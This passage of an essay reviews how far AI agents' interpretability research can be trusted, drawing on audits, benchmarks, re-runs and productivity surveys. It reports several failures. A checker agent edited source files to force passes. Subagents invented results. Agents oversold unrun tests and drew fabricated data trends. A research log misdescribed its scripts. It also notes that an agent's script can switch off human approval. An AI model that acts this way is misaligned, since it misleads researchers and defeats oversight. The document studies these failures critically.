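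A plan has two main kinds of step. A query step selects, groups or counts data, and gives the same answer each time it runs on the same data. A Reading step sends the selected data to a language model with a question. The worked example in Transluce's *Analysis Plans* finds common mistakes in a collection of transcripts as follows:

1. A query selects 100 transcripts.
2. A Reading step sends each transcript to a language model separately and asks for a one- or two-sentence summary of any mistakes, which takes 100 calls to the model.
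3. A query gathers the 100 summaries into one row of a table.
4. A Reading step sends that row to a model in a single call and asks it to sort the mistakes into five to ten categories.

When the agent's script requests the results, or ends, Docent receives the whole plan. If approval is on, a person must look at each Reading step's prompt and inputs and click a button before the step runs. The person can't edit the plan in the interface, so they have to tell the agent what to change. After a step runs, its results appear in a table, and the language model has to cite the items that support its claims.

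In Transluce's demonstration, Claude Code wrote a plan to look for cheating in agents' solutions to SWE-rebench, a set of programming problems. The first step picked 200 runs that the benchmark had marked as solved. A reviewer can see from this step that the plan can't measure cheating in failed runs. If it flagged 10 of the 200, that would be 5% of the sample, but the rate across all runs could be quite different. Someone who saw only "cheating rate: 5%" in a final report could easily miss this.

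A reviewer still needs to understand the line of code. The query sorts the runs by ID and takes the first 200. This is a reasonable sample if the IDs are random, but if the database numbers runs in order, the query picks the 200 oldest, which may all come from an early model.

Approval also has gaps. It applies only to Reading steps, so queries can run without it. Users can set their account to approve everything automatically, and the agent's script can override that setting by turning automatic approval on or off. A researcher who relies on approval should check the script for an override, or at least be suspicious if a Reading step doesn't pause for approval.

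Interpretability researchers could use Analysis Plans for the part of an experiment that involves reading text. Suppose an agent steers a language model to be less sycophantic and has a second model judge 400 answers. A plan would show the researcher the judge's instructions before the judge read any answers. The researcher would have to check separately that the steering vector was computed correctly and applied.

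### Reading the code: the soft-prompt project

In 2026 an amateur researcher with three to five hours a week for research tested whether an agent could do interpretability work mostly on its own. The researcher had Claude Opus 4.6 study soft prompts, running it in Claude Code on a machine with one H100, a processor widely used to train AI models. An ordinary, or "hard", prompt is text, which a language model converts into lists of numbers before processing it. A soft prompt is made of such numbers from the start. A training procedure adjusts them until they make the model behave as wanted, so they usually don't correspond to any words a person could read.

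The researcher wanted to know whether a program could break a soft prompt down into a weighted set of hard prompts, and how faithful and readable the result would be. The researcher also wanted to know whether a soft prompt could imitate a LoRA, a small set of extra weights trained to change a model's behaviour. The session lasted about 36 hours, and the researcher was present for a couple of them. Much of the session went to inefficient training code with unnecessarily large batches.

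One researcher ran into problems when writing up results from work done by Claude. Claude had produced a huge amount of output and a research log, and much of the work looked solid in the log. But ablations and obvious follow-ups were often missing, and Claude hadn't noted this in the log. The scripts sometimes only loosely matched what the log described. Most of what the researcher checked had no obvious mistakes, but there were enough surprises that the researcher didn't trust the unchecked parts and gave up on the project.

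This was probably the right decision, though it may seem harsh because most of the work was fine. A log saves a reviewer time only if it reliably describes the scripts. A reviewer who reads ten scripts and finds that the log described them all correctly has some reason to trust its description of the eleventh. If the log was misleading about three of the ten, the reviewer has to read the eleventh script too.

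The researcher tentatively answered "kinda" to whether a soft prompt could be broken down, "kinda" to whether the result was readable and faithful, and "not really" to whether a soft prompt could imitate a LoRA. The researcher warned that even these answers were uncertain, and concluded with low confidence that soft prompts probably aren't a very exciting technique. Low confidence is appropriate because an undetected bug could make a good technique look unpromising.

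Researchers can also find errors without reading more of the code. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) argues that reading every line "has never been the most effective way to validate a change" to software. The smiling-face experiment supports him. If 40% of the smiling prompts describe weddings, a random 20 of them will include about eight, and a person can read 20 prompts in a minute or two. Reading the script could take much longer and would never reveal the problem. In the soft-prompt project, though, the errors were often in the relation between the log and the scripts, and it's hard to see how anybody could have found them without opening the scripts.

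### Running it again

Rerunning the same code helps mainly when a result depended on something temporary, such as a forgotten hook in memory or a particular random seed. A fresh start clears the hook, and a new seed shows how much of the effect was due to chance. A rerun can also expose a number in a report that no code produced. It normally won't reveal a bug in the script, because the bug will produce the same wrong answer again.

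An agent can make experiments easier to re-run if the researcher asks for this at the start. Saponati's instructions for a new project require every training run to save its full settings, the exact command, the code version, the installed software and the results. They also let the agent change the stored baseline, the earlier score that new results have to beat, only through a command that records a reason. Without that rule, an agent could lower the baseline and appear to have made progress.

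It's also worth checking whether a second run reuses results from the first. Docent stores the output of each step and reuses it if the step's inputs and settings are unchanged. This saves money when a researcher adds a step to the end of a plan, but the language model doesn't judge the old transcripts again, so identical results don't show that its judgements are consistent.

Rewriting the experiment from scratch takes the most work and catches more errors, since a second programmer is unlikely to make the same mistake. The mentor who recommends brutal feedback also tells newcomers to rewrite their key experiments by hand before publishing if agents wrote most of the code. The rewrite should use new prompts too.

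### What the reviewer has to know

BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, gives newcomers nearly the opposite advice about code. In *Why you should vibe-code your AI safety research sprint project*, it tells people doing a 30-hour project to let language models write all of it. It argues that the scarce skill is choosing good experiments and learning from surprising results, and that beginners who spend the 30 hours programming get little practice at this. BlueDot agrees that beginners must make sure the code carries out the experiment they intended, and suggests they do so by asking the same model for a summary and then asking it questions "until you are confident it is doing it right".

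A beginner can become confident in a result for bad reasons. The sarcasm probe, for example, scored 99% by recognising its templates. A careful beginner might ask whether the test prompts were kept out of training, and the agent would truthfully answer yes. One message asking whether prompts from the same template appear in both the training and test sets could expose the problem, but a beginner who doesn't know to ask this could ask 20 other questions and become steadily more confident.

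In September 2025, the mentor advised newcomers to use language models heavily but to learn the basic techniques first. They should understand methods such as probing and patching well enough to program them on a small model like GPT-2. They can use Claude Code for throwaway work and first drafts, but if a draft has many bugs, they should read the code themselves or start again. The mentor considers Claude Code tempting but bad for learning, and prefers an editor that makes the model's code easier to read.

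BlueDot and the mentor disagree less than their advice suggests. BlueDot's advice is for a short exercise meant mainly as practice, and the mentor also recommends quick, disposable projects at that stage. If a beginner spends 30 hours on a wrong result, learns from it and claims little, the harm is small. The disagreement matters when the result is good enough to publish. BlueDot encourages publishing because sharing a project is how people get feedback and their next opportunity, but the mentor's advice is safer for anything that others might rely on.

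The soft-prompt project is a good test of BlueDot's method because the researcher was not a complete beginner. They knew enough to find parts of the code suspicious, but not enough to be sure of catching every mistake, and concluded that an agent couldn't do good research under their supervision. A more expert supervisor might have got usable results from the same agent. The researcher also found reviewing an agent's code slightly annoying in a familiar project and far worse in an unfamiliar field.

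The mentor's list of research skills helps explain why. According to the list, people get feedback on writing and debugging an experiment within minutes or hours, but take much longer to learn to notice when a result doesn't support the claim. Agents now do most of the writing and debugging, and reviewing their work depends on the skill that takes longer to learn. The mentor expected the advice on language models to become outdated quickly, and agents have become better programmers since then. But the soft-prompt project used a newer model, and its author still lacked knowledge of the field.

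Other checks require less expertise. Anybody can see that a file called "examples-of-sycophancy" gives away the answer. A beginner can also use an expert's check without fully understanding the error it is meant to catch. For instance, the mentor warns that different language models use different conversation formats, and that the wrong format may corrupt the results while only slightly reducing a model's performance. The mentor suggests running the model on a standard test and comparing its score with the official one.

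### How much a spot check finds

Few people will read everything an agent produces in 36 hours, so they usually check a sample. Suppose an agent has run 40 experiments, two of them are flawed, and the researcher picks eight at random. The chance of picking neither flawed one is

(32 × 31) / (40 × 39) = 0.64

so the sample includes at least one flawed experiment about 36% of the time. Almost two times in three, the researcher reads eight sound experiments and may well conclude that the whole set is sound. To have a 90% chance of including a flawed one, the researcher would have to check 27. These figures also assume that the researcher recognises a flaw on sight. If each flawed experiment that comes up has only an even chance of being recognised, the eight checks expose a problem about 19% of the time.

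Spot checks work much better when problems are common. If ten of the 40 experiments are flawed, a random sample of eight will include at least one of them about 92% of the time. The soft-prompt researcher kept finding surprises in a partial check, which suggests that they were common. A sample with no surprises would have been less informative. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, similarly says that spot-checking transcripts of AI evaluations may not catch infrequent behaviour such as cheating.

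CAISI suggests using AI tools to review more of the transcripts, and a critic agent can similarly help a researcher decide what to read. Suppose a critic flags 80% of flawed experiments and wrongly flags 20% of sound ones. (These rates are invented, since Goodfire doesn't publish any for its critics.) On average, it flags nine of the 40 experiments, and seven or eight of those are sound. Even though most of its flags are wrong, the flagged experiments include at least one of the two flawed ones 96% of the time (1 − 0.2²), compared with 40% for nine chosen at random.

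The advantage disappears if the critic misses the same mistakes as the agent. The critic could then do harm, because a researcher who reads only flagged experiments will never see the others. Also reading two or three unflagged experiments gives the researcher some chance of noticing what the critic misses.

### Validation debt

Goodfire uses the term "validation debt" for agents' work that piles up faster than people can review it. It considers the debt "deep" for software because agents can easily build an application too complex for people to understand. Only agents can then change it, which makes it even harder to understand. Bau's fractal page was becoming that complex when he went through the code himself. Goodfire considers the debt "shallow" for experiments because an unreviewed result doesn't stop researchers from working on related questions.

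That is true of experiments nobody uses. The soft-prompt project left a large pile of unreviewed work, and its author could abandon it. That meant losing 36 hours of processor time and the answers to some questions, but it broke no other project.

The claim is much weaker when one experiment builds on another. For example, researchers often start parallel follow-ups to a first success before anybody has had time to review it. Suppose each experiment has a 5% chance of containing a serious flaw. Ten unrelated experiments each have a 95% chance of being sound. But if each relies on the one before, the last is sound only if all ten are, which has about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰).

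Experiments can share an error even when none of them builds on another's results. Forty experiments on different questions may all use the same function to load activations, and if that function reads layer 19 instead of layer 20, all 40 are wrong. Researchers may also rely on an unreviewed result without running any more code, for example by dropping an idea because an agent reported that it had failed.

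A researcher who can't review everything should therefore start with the work that other results depend on. If 30 of the 40 experiments load the same saved smile vector, checking the script and prompts that produced it is more useful than checking any one of the 30. The remaining results can wait until somebody wants to use them, as long as people can tell which ones are unreviewed. Docent records which steps depend on which, so when somebody corrects a step and reruns the plan, the steps that used its output rerun too. With a folder of notebooks, somebody has to track those dependencies by hand.

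## What re-running and expert grading found

Most accounts so far come from people describing their own work with agents, and few count the results that turned out to be wrong. Several studies from 2026 do count failures. In one, a second agent re-ran 30 interpretability projects. In another, researchers graded papers that agents had written on the researchers' own unpublished questions. In a third, a language model read thousands of coding sessions. Their headline failure rates range from 0.1% to over 90%, largely because they count very different things as failures.

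### Re-running 30 interpretability projects

Bai and colleagues collected 30 projects in three groups of ten. In the first group, the agent had to replicate published work, such as finding the circuit GPT-2 uses to complete acronyms. In the second, it got open-ended questions with no known answer, such as how a model represents sarcasm. The third group contained repositories that people had written for their own research, including well-known work on locating and editing facts inside GPT models.

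MechEvalAgent, the agent that checked the projects, worked through a list of about 20 yes-or-no items. Some concern coherence, such as whether the code follows the plan, whether the conclusions match the results, and whether the main results come with error bars or another measure of uncertainty. Others concern reproducibility, including whether the code runs and whether a fresh copy of the model gets the same results from the plan and code alone. The fresh copy can't read the report, because it might repeat the report's conclusions. The last few items concern whether a finding holds for at least one new example or model.

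In MechEvalAgent, a re-run has to come within 5% of the original figure. The acronym project failed this test because its figure rose from 0.66 on the first 20 examples to 0.72 on the full dataset. The human judge for that project found no problem. The two figures may not conflict, however, because an ordinary correlation of 0.66 on 20 examples has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.31 to 0.85. If the agent had reported the number of examples and that range, readers could have seen that 0.72 was consistent with its first result.

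Over 90% of the 30 projects had at least one reproducibility failure, and 80% had at least one coherence failure. These figures sound worse than they are, partly because the checklist is long. Reproducibility alone has 11 items, so a project with an independent 80% chance of passing each one would still fail at least one 91% of the time (1 − 0.8¹¹). Some of the failures were also errors the agent had already fixed. Agents often got the size of an array wrong early in a notebook and corrected it in a later cell, but left the broken cell in place.

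The passing rule was also strict, because MechEvalAgent judged each project three times and an item passed only if all three runs passed it. If a run wrongly fails a sound item 5% of the time, the item fails 14% of the time under this rule (1 − 0.95³). The rule makes sense for a checker that tends to be lenient, and Bai and colleagues found that theirs tended to avoid giving negative feedback. But when they used a majority vote instead, the overall pass rate rose and agreement with the human judges reached 89.4%.

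Bai and colleagues give the 90% and 80% figures only for all 30 projects together. Other results separate the agents' work from people's:

| | Agent replications | Agent open-ended projects | Human repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of items passed | 75.0% | 75.7% | 78.9% |
| Projects that reported uncertainty for key results | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Agreement between MechEvalAgent and the human judge | 86.4% | 80.5% | 80.5% |
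| Average time the human judge needed | 1.0 hour | 2.3 hours | 3.35 hours |

The agents passed almost as many items as people did, and missing error bars could account for most of the gap. With about 20 items per project, a 60-percentage-point difference on one item changes the average by about three points. Asking for error bars in the instructions might therefore remove much of the gap.

Similar averages don't make the projects equally trustworthy, because every item has the same weight. A duplicated block of code lowers the average as much as a conclusion that contradicts the data. Seven of the 30 projects failed the item on justifying key choices and conclusions, and seven failed the item on whether the code carried out the plan. These two items matter much more than duplicated code for deciding whether to believe a result.

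The human judges found 87 failures. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these and another 51 that the judges had missed. If all 138 failures are real, the judges found 63% of them and MechEvalAgent found 86%. The judges found 67 of MechEvalAgent's 118 failures, or 57%. If they found the same share of all failures, there were about 153 in total (87 / 0.57), including about 15 that neither found. The real number missed by both is probably higher, since failures that are hard for a person to notice may also be hard for an agent.

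Some of the 51 are debatable, however. The judges and MechEvalAgent agreed only 30 to 40% of the time on whether code was redundant. When an agent copied a block of code to run it on different inputs, MechEvalAgent flagged the copy as redundant, but the judges didn't.

The study supports Goodfire's view that human checking is the bottleneck. The judges took 2.2 hours per project on average, so one person would need more than two working weeks to judge 40 projects. MechEvalAgent usually took less than 30 minutes for an agent's project and about an hour for a human repository. The study also supports opening the code instead of relying on the write-up. Versions of MechEvalAgent that could read only the report, or could read the code but not run it, agreed with the judges about 45% of the time, which is worse than guessing on a yes-or-no question. This was partly because they marked too many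 items as failed.

The human verdicts are a shaky standard, though. Three of the study's authors judged the projects, with only one judge for each, so nobody knows how often two judges would have agreed. The team also built both the research agent and the checker with Scribe, so the checker could easily miss the same problems with a method that the research agent missed.

In early runs, the checker sometimes edited a project's source files to justify a pass, although its instructions forbade this. Bai and colleagues restricted its access to the files and used version control to detect changes. In *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk about the unfinished work, Chenhao Tan said the team did not know how to evaluate MechEvalAgent itself.

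### Tests with a known answer

Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested in *Mechanist* whether agents could design sound experiments for a given claim. They gave three systems only the claim to test from each of 16 recent interpretability papers, without the paper or its code. Three human experts and two language models scored each attempt. The rubric covered many of the problems in Bai and colleagues' projects, such as using a smaller dataset without saying so or calling a correlation causal.

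The human experts gave Mechanist, the team's own system, scores of 83% to 92% in four areas, about 9 to 13% higher than they gave Claude Code running Opus 4.8. Claude Code therefore did most of what the rubric required without special preparation, which supports Chenhao Tan's remark that researchers can just tell it to find a circuit. Claude Code's results varied by topic, however, and it scored only 48.2% on claims about safety. These percentages measure the quality of the experiments, not how often an agent reached the right answer.

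The comparison between the two systems is less reliable because Mechanist's developers ran the test. Model judges gave Mechanist a smaller lead than human experts did, and ranked it first in only five of nine topics. Wang and colleagues think this is because human experts are more sensitive to subtle errors in method. That may be right, but if the experts could tell which system produced each attempt, their expectations could also explain the difference.

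In September, Yuqiao Tan, He and colleagues (2026), in *SAEScientist-Bench*, tested the kind of search that Goodfire had tried on Evo 2. They gave ten agents a concept, such as text in Portuguese, and an SAE for Gemma-2-9B-IT, an open language model. Each agent had to pick the one feature out of 131,072 that best represented the concept, and could write test sentences to see which features responded. The study compared the agents' choices for 20 concepts with reference features chosen by experts.

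The best agents were nearly as good as the experts at finding selective features, which respond to the concept and not to similar text. Tan and colleagues scored selectivity as

100 × max(0, 2 × AUROC − 1),

where AUROC is the chance that a random text about the concept activates the feature more strongly than a random control text does. The top agent scored 92.91 and the experts' features scored 98.92, which correspond to chances of roughly 96% and 99%.

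The agents did much worse on steering. A judge model rated from 0 to 4 how strongly the steered output expressed the concept. The score was the improvement over the better of two controls, an unsteered output and one steered with a random vector. The best agent improved the rating by about 1.3 points on average, compared with 2.3 for the experts' features (scores of 31.47 and 57.75 out of 100).

Tan and colleagues conclude that agents struggle with causal validation, but their set-up gave the agents little chance to do any. During the search, an agent could measure activations but couldn't steer the model, so it had to guess which of its candidate features would change the output. Some of the reference features also came from public steering presets, so people had probably picked them because they steer well. The result is better evidence that a selective feature may be a poor one for steering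 than that agents struggle with causal validation. A researcher who wants a feature for steering should let the agent test its candidates by steering with them.

The agents' mistakes in reading their own measurements are harder to blame on the set-up. In one search for a Portuguese feature, Claude Opus 5 wrote matching sentences in Portuguese, Spanish and English. The feature it chose responded more strongly to the English sentence (4.50) than to the Portuguese one (3.81), and steering with it produced no Portuguese. GLM-5.2 was looking for a feature for clinical symptoms and chose one that responded strongly to a medical history containing no symptoms, but described this response as negligible. Both cases resemble the −4.2% circuit and support Goodfire's claim that agents interpret results too optimistically.

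But Opus 5 also worked as a careful researcher would. While looking for a feature for cats, it tested a promising candidate on "copycat killer" and "catalytic converter". The candidate responded to both, so it was detecting the letters "cat", and Opus 5 rejected it. One good or bad run is therefore weak evidence of how the same model will do on the next concept.

### Unpublished research questions

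In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents a more open-ended task than finding a feature for Portuguese. They took the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but had not yet made public, so the agents couldn't know the answers. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of API credit, money for processors and access to the internet. The papers' authors then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

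One of the questions, close to interpretability, is whether a language model's personality traits can be measured and controlled as directions in its weights. The method resembles steering, except that the vector is the difference between a model's weights before and after finetuning rather than between activations. Clément Dumas, whose instruction file for Claude came up earlier, co-wrote the original paper.

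The other question is how to raise an alarm when a model that makes predictions from tabular data becomes less accurate on new data. This is further from interpretability because it is mainly a reliability problem. But the agent could read the model's activations and gradients, and it tried several internal signals as possible warnings, which is similar to testing probes.

The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired rented machines that kept crashing, and produced complete papers. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the scaffold, extend the deadline by 24 hours, and ask for a more readable draft. Of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand, nine expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The study therefore strongly supports researchers who say they can leave running experiments to agents.

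But the papers were bad. The one on personality traits got 2 out of 6, a reject, and the one on the alarm got 1, a strong reject. The reviewers objected mainly to choices that agents often make without being asked. In the personality paper, the agent trained models on text typical of a trait, such as formality, and then measured the trait mainly by counting words from a list. The score could therefore rise because the model had picked up the vocabulary, even if it had not become more formal in other ways. The agent also compared its trait directions with random ones, and the reviewer wanted an additional, stricter control from a model finetuned on ordinary instructions. Random directions are a weak control here for much the same reason that a random vector is in a steering experiment.

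In the alarm paper, the agent tried a few internal signals, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. He added that, in his experience, those particular signals don't work. The agent's experimental results were therefore probably right, but they didn't support its conclusion.

Kirgis and colleagues identify five recurring failures from the agents' logs:

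- **Poor judgement of what counts as good research.** The agents based broad conclusions on small datasets that were synthetic or that they had picked by hand.
- **Uncreative responses to problems.** Their own AI reviewer never accepted a draft in 15 rounds of revision. The agents mostly responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats.
- **Failure to backtrack.** The agent working on the alarm had rejected six approaches within 14 hours. It never looked for another, although it had more than 100 hours left.
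- **Poor awareness of resources.** Both agents spent less than half of their API credit, and one declared itself finished seven hours early.
- **Instruction drift.** The agents acknowledged rules about exploration time and paper length, then ignored them. Both papers were over the page limit.

The AI reviewers noticed many of the problems that the human reviewers later raised, including the hand-picked traits. But they listed the serious problems alongside many minor ones, and the agents gave all of them similar weight. Both agents also trusted the most lenient external reviewing tool too much. Goodfire's critic agents may well find real errors, but a researcher still has to decide which ones require restarting the project.

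Critics did better at catching false reports. Kirgis and colleagues found five cases in which a subagent invented or misrepresented results, and the main agent, which had been told to double-check the subagents' work, caught all five. The researchers found no significant attempt to make the final papers look better by hiding or misrepresenting results. The agents started with ambitious claims and gave them up when the data didn't support them. This is some evidence that agents don't always lean towards optimism. They also gave up on ideas after weak tests, as Claude did in the SAE project when it wrongly declared that an idea didn't work.

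Kirgis and colleagues repeated the alarm experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex to see whether the scaffold or the model had caused the earlier problems. The new agent found a dataset with a real-world shift, an improvement on the mostly artificial shifts used before. But its experiments were too small to settle the question, and it made no new contribution. Its trouble with resources was the opposite of the earlier agent's, as it spent all $3,000 in just over two days and had little left for writing. The comparison relies on Kirgis and colleagues' own reading, because they report no grade from the paper's authors for this run.

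The grading was not blind. The reviewers knew that an agent had written the papers, had already answered the same questions in their own way, and were co-authors of the study. Some members of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, as they point out. These factors could have affected a close decision. They are less likely to explain scores of 1 and 2, because the reviewers gave specific reasons that other experts can check. The circular word count would be a problem no matter who wrote the paper.

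Two papers are a very small sample. The agents also had to submit a result and couldn't report that they had failed to find an answer, which may have led them to present weak negative results as findings. A researcher can easily change this by telling the agent that "I couldn't settle this" is an acceptable result. Kirgis and colleagues also didn't test Silico or other agents built for interpretability. Their study weakens Dan Balsam's claim that research has crossed the same threshold as programming, but only for general agents working without a researcher to guide them.

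### Misleading claims in ordinary coding sessions

In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Transluce had Claude Opus 5 judge whether agents in real coding sessions had oversold their work, meaning that a reasonable user would think better of the work than the evidence in the transcript supported. The sessions came from SWE-chat, a public collection, and from Transluce's own staff.

| Sessions | Severe overselling | Non-severe overselling | Total |
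|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat (4,788) | 1.8% | 32.9% | 34.7% |
| Transluce (3,627) | 0.1% | 5.6% | 5.7% |

Overselling is either very rare or happens in a third of all sessions, depending on which row and column one quotes. The non-severe cases can be minor. In one, an agent listed a link in a website's sidebar under "Verified working" although it couldn't see the page without logging in. The judge also counted a misleading claim even if the agent corrected it later or the claim was about a side issue, so the 34.7% is not the share of sessions that ended with a false result.

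The difference between the two sets of sessions is hard to interpret because Transluce's staff, who study agents for a living, may give better instructions but probably also set different tasks. For the same reason, Transluce warns against comparing models. Opus 4.6 oversold in 34.5% of its SWE-chat sessions and Opus 4.7 in 17.4%, but Opus 4.7 had only 46 sessions.

For a researcher, the main problem with the 1.8% figure is the definition of "severe". A case qualifies if its consequences are serious or the agent's conduct is flagrant. Serious consequences include putting untested code into production, hiding a security flaw or misreporting an irreversible operation. A wrong experimental result normally has none of these consequences, even if somebody spends a month building on it. Overselling in research would therefore have to be flagrant to count as severe, for example because the agent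 invented data or knew its claim was false. The table shows how the rubric would probably apply to errors described earlier.

| What the agent did | Overselling? | Severe? |
|---|---|---|
| Drew an invented trend after a download failed and presented it as data | Yes | Yes, because inventing results counts as flagrant |
| Reported 0.66 without saying that it came from 20 examples | Probably | Probably not |
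| Called −4.2% strong support | Yes, because its own output contradicted the claim | Debatable; it depends on whether the agent misunderstood the number |
| Reported 99% for a sarcasm probe that had learned the templates | No, because the report matches the output | No |
| Made a "smile" vector from prompts full of weddings | No, if it described its steps correctly | No |

Transluce's results support the reports of agents claiming to have run ablations or tests they hadn't run, since the judge found similar claims in ordinary programming. The results also suggest that the most alarming reports describe unusual cases, because about 98% of the public sessions contained no severe overselling. However, these were software sessions, and Ryan Greenblatt expects more misbehaviour on hard tasks that are difficult to check.

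The judge's accuracy matters a lot when severe cases are this rare. The 1.8% amounts to about 86 of the 4,788 sessions. If the judge wrongly marked 1% of all sessions as severe, about 48 of those 86 would be errors. To prevent such errors, Transluce read some of the cases itself and, while refining the rubric, had GPT-5.6 Sol argue against the severe verdicts. It doesn't give an error rate for the finished judge.

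The judge can also miss cases, especially when an agent leaves something out. It has to check the whole transcript to establish that an agent never ran a required check. It can't see the full codebase either, so it often can't determine how much a skipped test mattered.

Errors that the agent never noticed are a bigger gap for research. The judge compares what the agent told the user with what the agent saw. If the agent never printed the smiling-face prompts, the weddings don't appear in the transcript. The faulty line that split the sarcasm data would appear, and a good judge might recognise the problem, but the rubric wouldn't count it because the agent reported its score accurately.

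## How far reports of speed and reliability can be believed

Most claims about speed rely on the person who did the work to estimate how long it would have taken without an agent. Re-running the work can show that a result was wrong, but it can't check that estimate.

### What staff estimate

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people across its research teams. The median respondent estimated producing around four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI models. Anthropic asked about the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, presumably to exclude work done only because agents made it easy. It expects the true figure to be somewhat lower, since many respondents may not have thought carefully about the definition or their own biases, but it finds the overall claim plausible.

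An earlier survey produced a much smaller number. In August 2025, Anthropic asked 132 of its engineers and researchers how much Claude raised their productivity, and the average answer was 50% (*How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, 2025). Anthropic's best models at the time were Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. About half of the respondents answered a Slack post, and the rest were among 207 people the survey team messaged directly. Anthropic warns that people with strong opinions about Claude may have been more likely to reply, and that staff may have inflated their answers because the survey wasn't anonymous.

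Better models probably explain part of the rise from 1.5 times to four times, but the wording of a question also has a large effect on the answers. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers and PhD students. When METR asked how much faster AI made their tasks, the median answer was three times. When it asked in three different ways how much more valuable AI made their work, the medians were between 1.4 and 2 times. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the sample may not be typical.

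Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* describes several things that "four times as productive" could mean. One is that AI is as useful to Anthropic as having everyone work four times as fast at everything, including thinking and meetings, without AI. Another is that last week's work would have taken four weeks without AI. The second claim is much weaker, because last week's work may include things that nobody would have bothered to do by hand. The author thinks the first claim is very unlikely and guesses, with low confidence, that the multiplier in that sense is about 1.55.

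### What trials and company data have found

The best-known measurement, now mainly of historical interest, is a randomised trial that METR ran in the first half of 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers still believed it had made them faster. They overestimated its effect by about 40 percentage points on average, which implies they thought it had cut their time by roughly a fifth. METR knows of no other study that has compared people's estimates with experimental results for the same people on the same measure.

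METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports that tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI (the interval runs from 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero change. METR still believes AI was probably helping developers more by early 2026 than a year before, but considers its data very weak evidence of how much more.

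Developers who liked AI most were the least willing to work without it. Some declined to join METR's trial, though METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. Suppose a developer has one such task and nine others that take ten hours each with or without AI. AI reduces the total from 110 hours to 92, a saving of 16%. If the developer keeps the 20-hour task out of the trial, the measured saving is zero.

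Correcting for this would probably not bring the result near the staff estimates for these developers and tools. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) re-analysed the data using values chosen to favour high speedups, and estimated a speedup of 20%. But no re-analysis can recover data from people who refused to take part, and the trial took place before Mythos Preview.

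Anthropic has also considered whether the fourfold productivity gain its staff estimated has sped up its overall progress. In its April 2026 system card for Mythos Preview, which covers the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic reports that its models had been improving 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where it split the trend. It nevertheless concluded that AI assistance had not doubled its pace. Based on interviews with the people involved, it attributes the gains it could identify to human research, but it can't publish most of the details. It also estimates that fourfold productivity would make overall progress less than twice as fast, because researchers still need computing power to test their ideas.

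Redwood Research's rough model shows how this could happen. It assumes that

research speed = (labour speed)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45,

so making everyone four times as fast with the same computing power makes research about 2.15 times as fast. It also assumes that research accounts for two-thirds of AI progress and larger training runs for the rest, which brings the overall speedup down to about 1.75. Redwood Research agrees with Anthropic that the result is below two, but not about the margin. On its model, labour would have to become only about 5.3 times as fast for progress to double, whereas Anthropic estimated that doubling would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it observed. Anthropic's conclusion may also be out of date, since it reported a large increase in the work Claude leads between February and August 2026.

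None of these studies measured interpretability work. METR's trials covered open-source software, and Anthropic's estimate covers AI development in general. Agents might be better suited to experiment code than to the software in METR's first trial, because experiment code is often short and new, while the developers in that trial already knew their projects very well. But deciding whether a result such as 150 smiling faces means anything is usually harder than confirming that a bug is gone, so researchers could spend the time they save on code checking the result.

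### What makes the estimates too high or too low

People seem to overestimate their speedup because they misremember how much time they spent, at least in METR's first trial. Waiting for an agent takes little effort, so they may remember it as taking little time, although memory errors could in principle also lead to underestimates. Working with several agents makes the problem worse. Developers in METR's second trial often did something unrelated while an agent worked, and some found it hard to report how long each task had taken.

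Counting code instead of findings also makes agents look better. Anthropic calls its eightfold rise in merged code per engineer "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain. The overstatement could be larger in interpretability, because an agent can write five versions of the smiling-face experiment, and so five times as much code, without settling whether *v* represents smiles or weddings.

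Extra work can raise an estimate of speed without helping the project much. Suppose a researcher spends four hours of a 40-hour week having an agent build a website for browsing the generated faces that would have taken 120 hours to build by hand. The other 36 hours go at the usual speed. Without AI, the week's work would have taken 156 hours, so the researcher can truthfully report being 3.9 times as fast. METR uses a similar calculation to explain why answers about speed exceed answers about value.

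This kind of work was already common at Anthropic in 2025. Respondents used Claude in 59% of their work and estimated that 27% of that work wouldn't have happened otherwise, which suggests that about 16% of all their work was extra (0.27 × 0.59). Some of it may have been very valuable. If the website lets the researcher notice that half the smiling faces are at weddings, it could save the project, and a question about speed would miss most of that benefit.

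Leaving out abandoned projects makes the average reported speedup too high. Suppose five projects would each take 100 hours by hand. With an agent, four take 60 hours each, and the researcher abandons the fifth after 60 hours because the results can't be trusted. If the researcher reports only the four successes, the agent made the work 1.67 times as fast. If all five count, the researcher spent 300 hours on results that would have taken 400 by hand, which is 1.33 times as fast. This assumes that all five would have succeeded by hand, which favors working by hand. In a trial, missing tasks can instead make the speedup look too small. Some developers in METR's trial were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI. If the unfinished tasks were the hardest, leaving them out makes working by hand look faster than it was.

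Companies that sell agents usually have a commercial reason to report a high number, because customers are more likely to pay for an agent if they are told it will multiply their output by 4 rather than by 1.25. But Anthropic also has reasons to report a low number, because it would have to treat its models as more dangerous if there were evidence that they could replace researchers or greatly speed up AI development.

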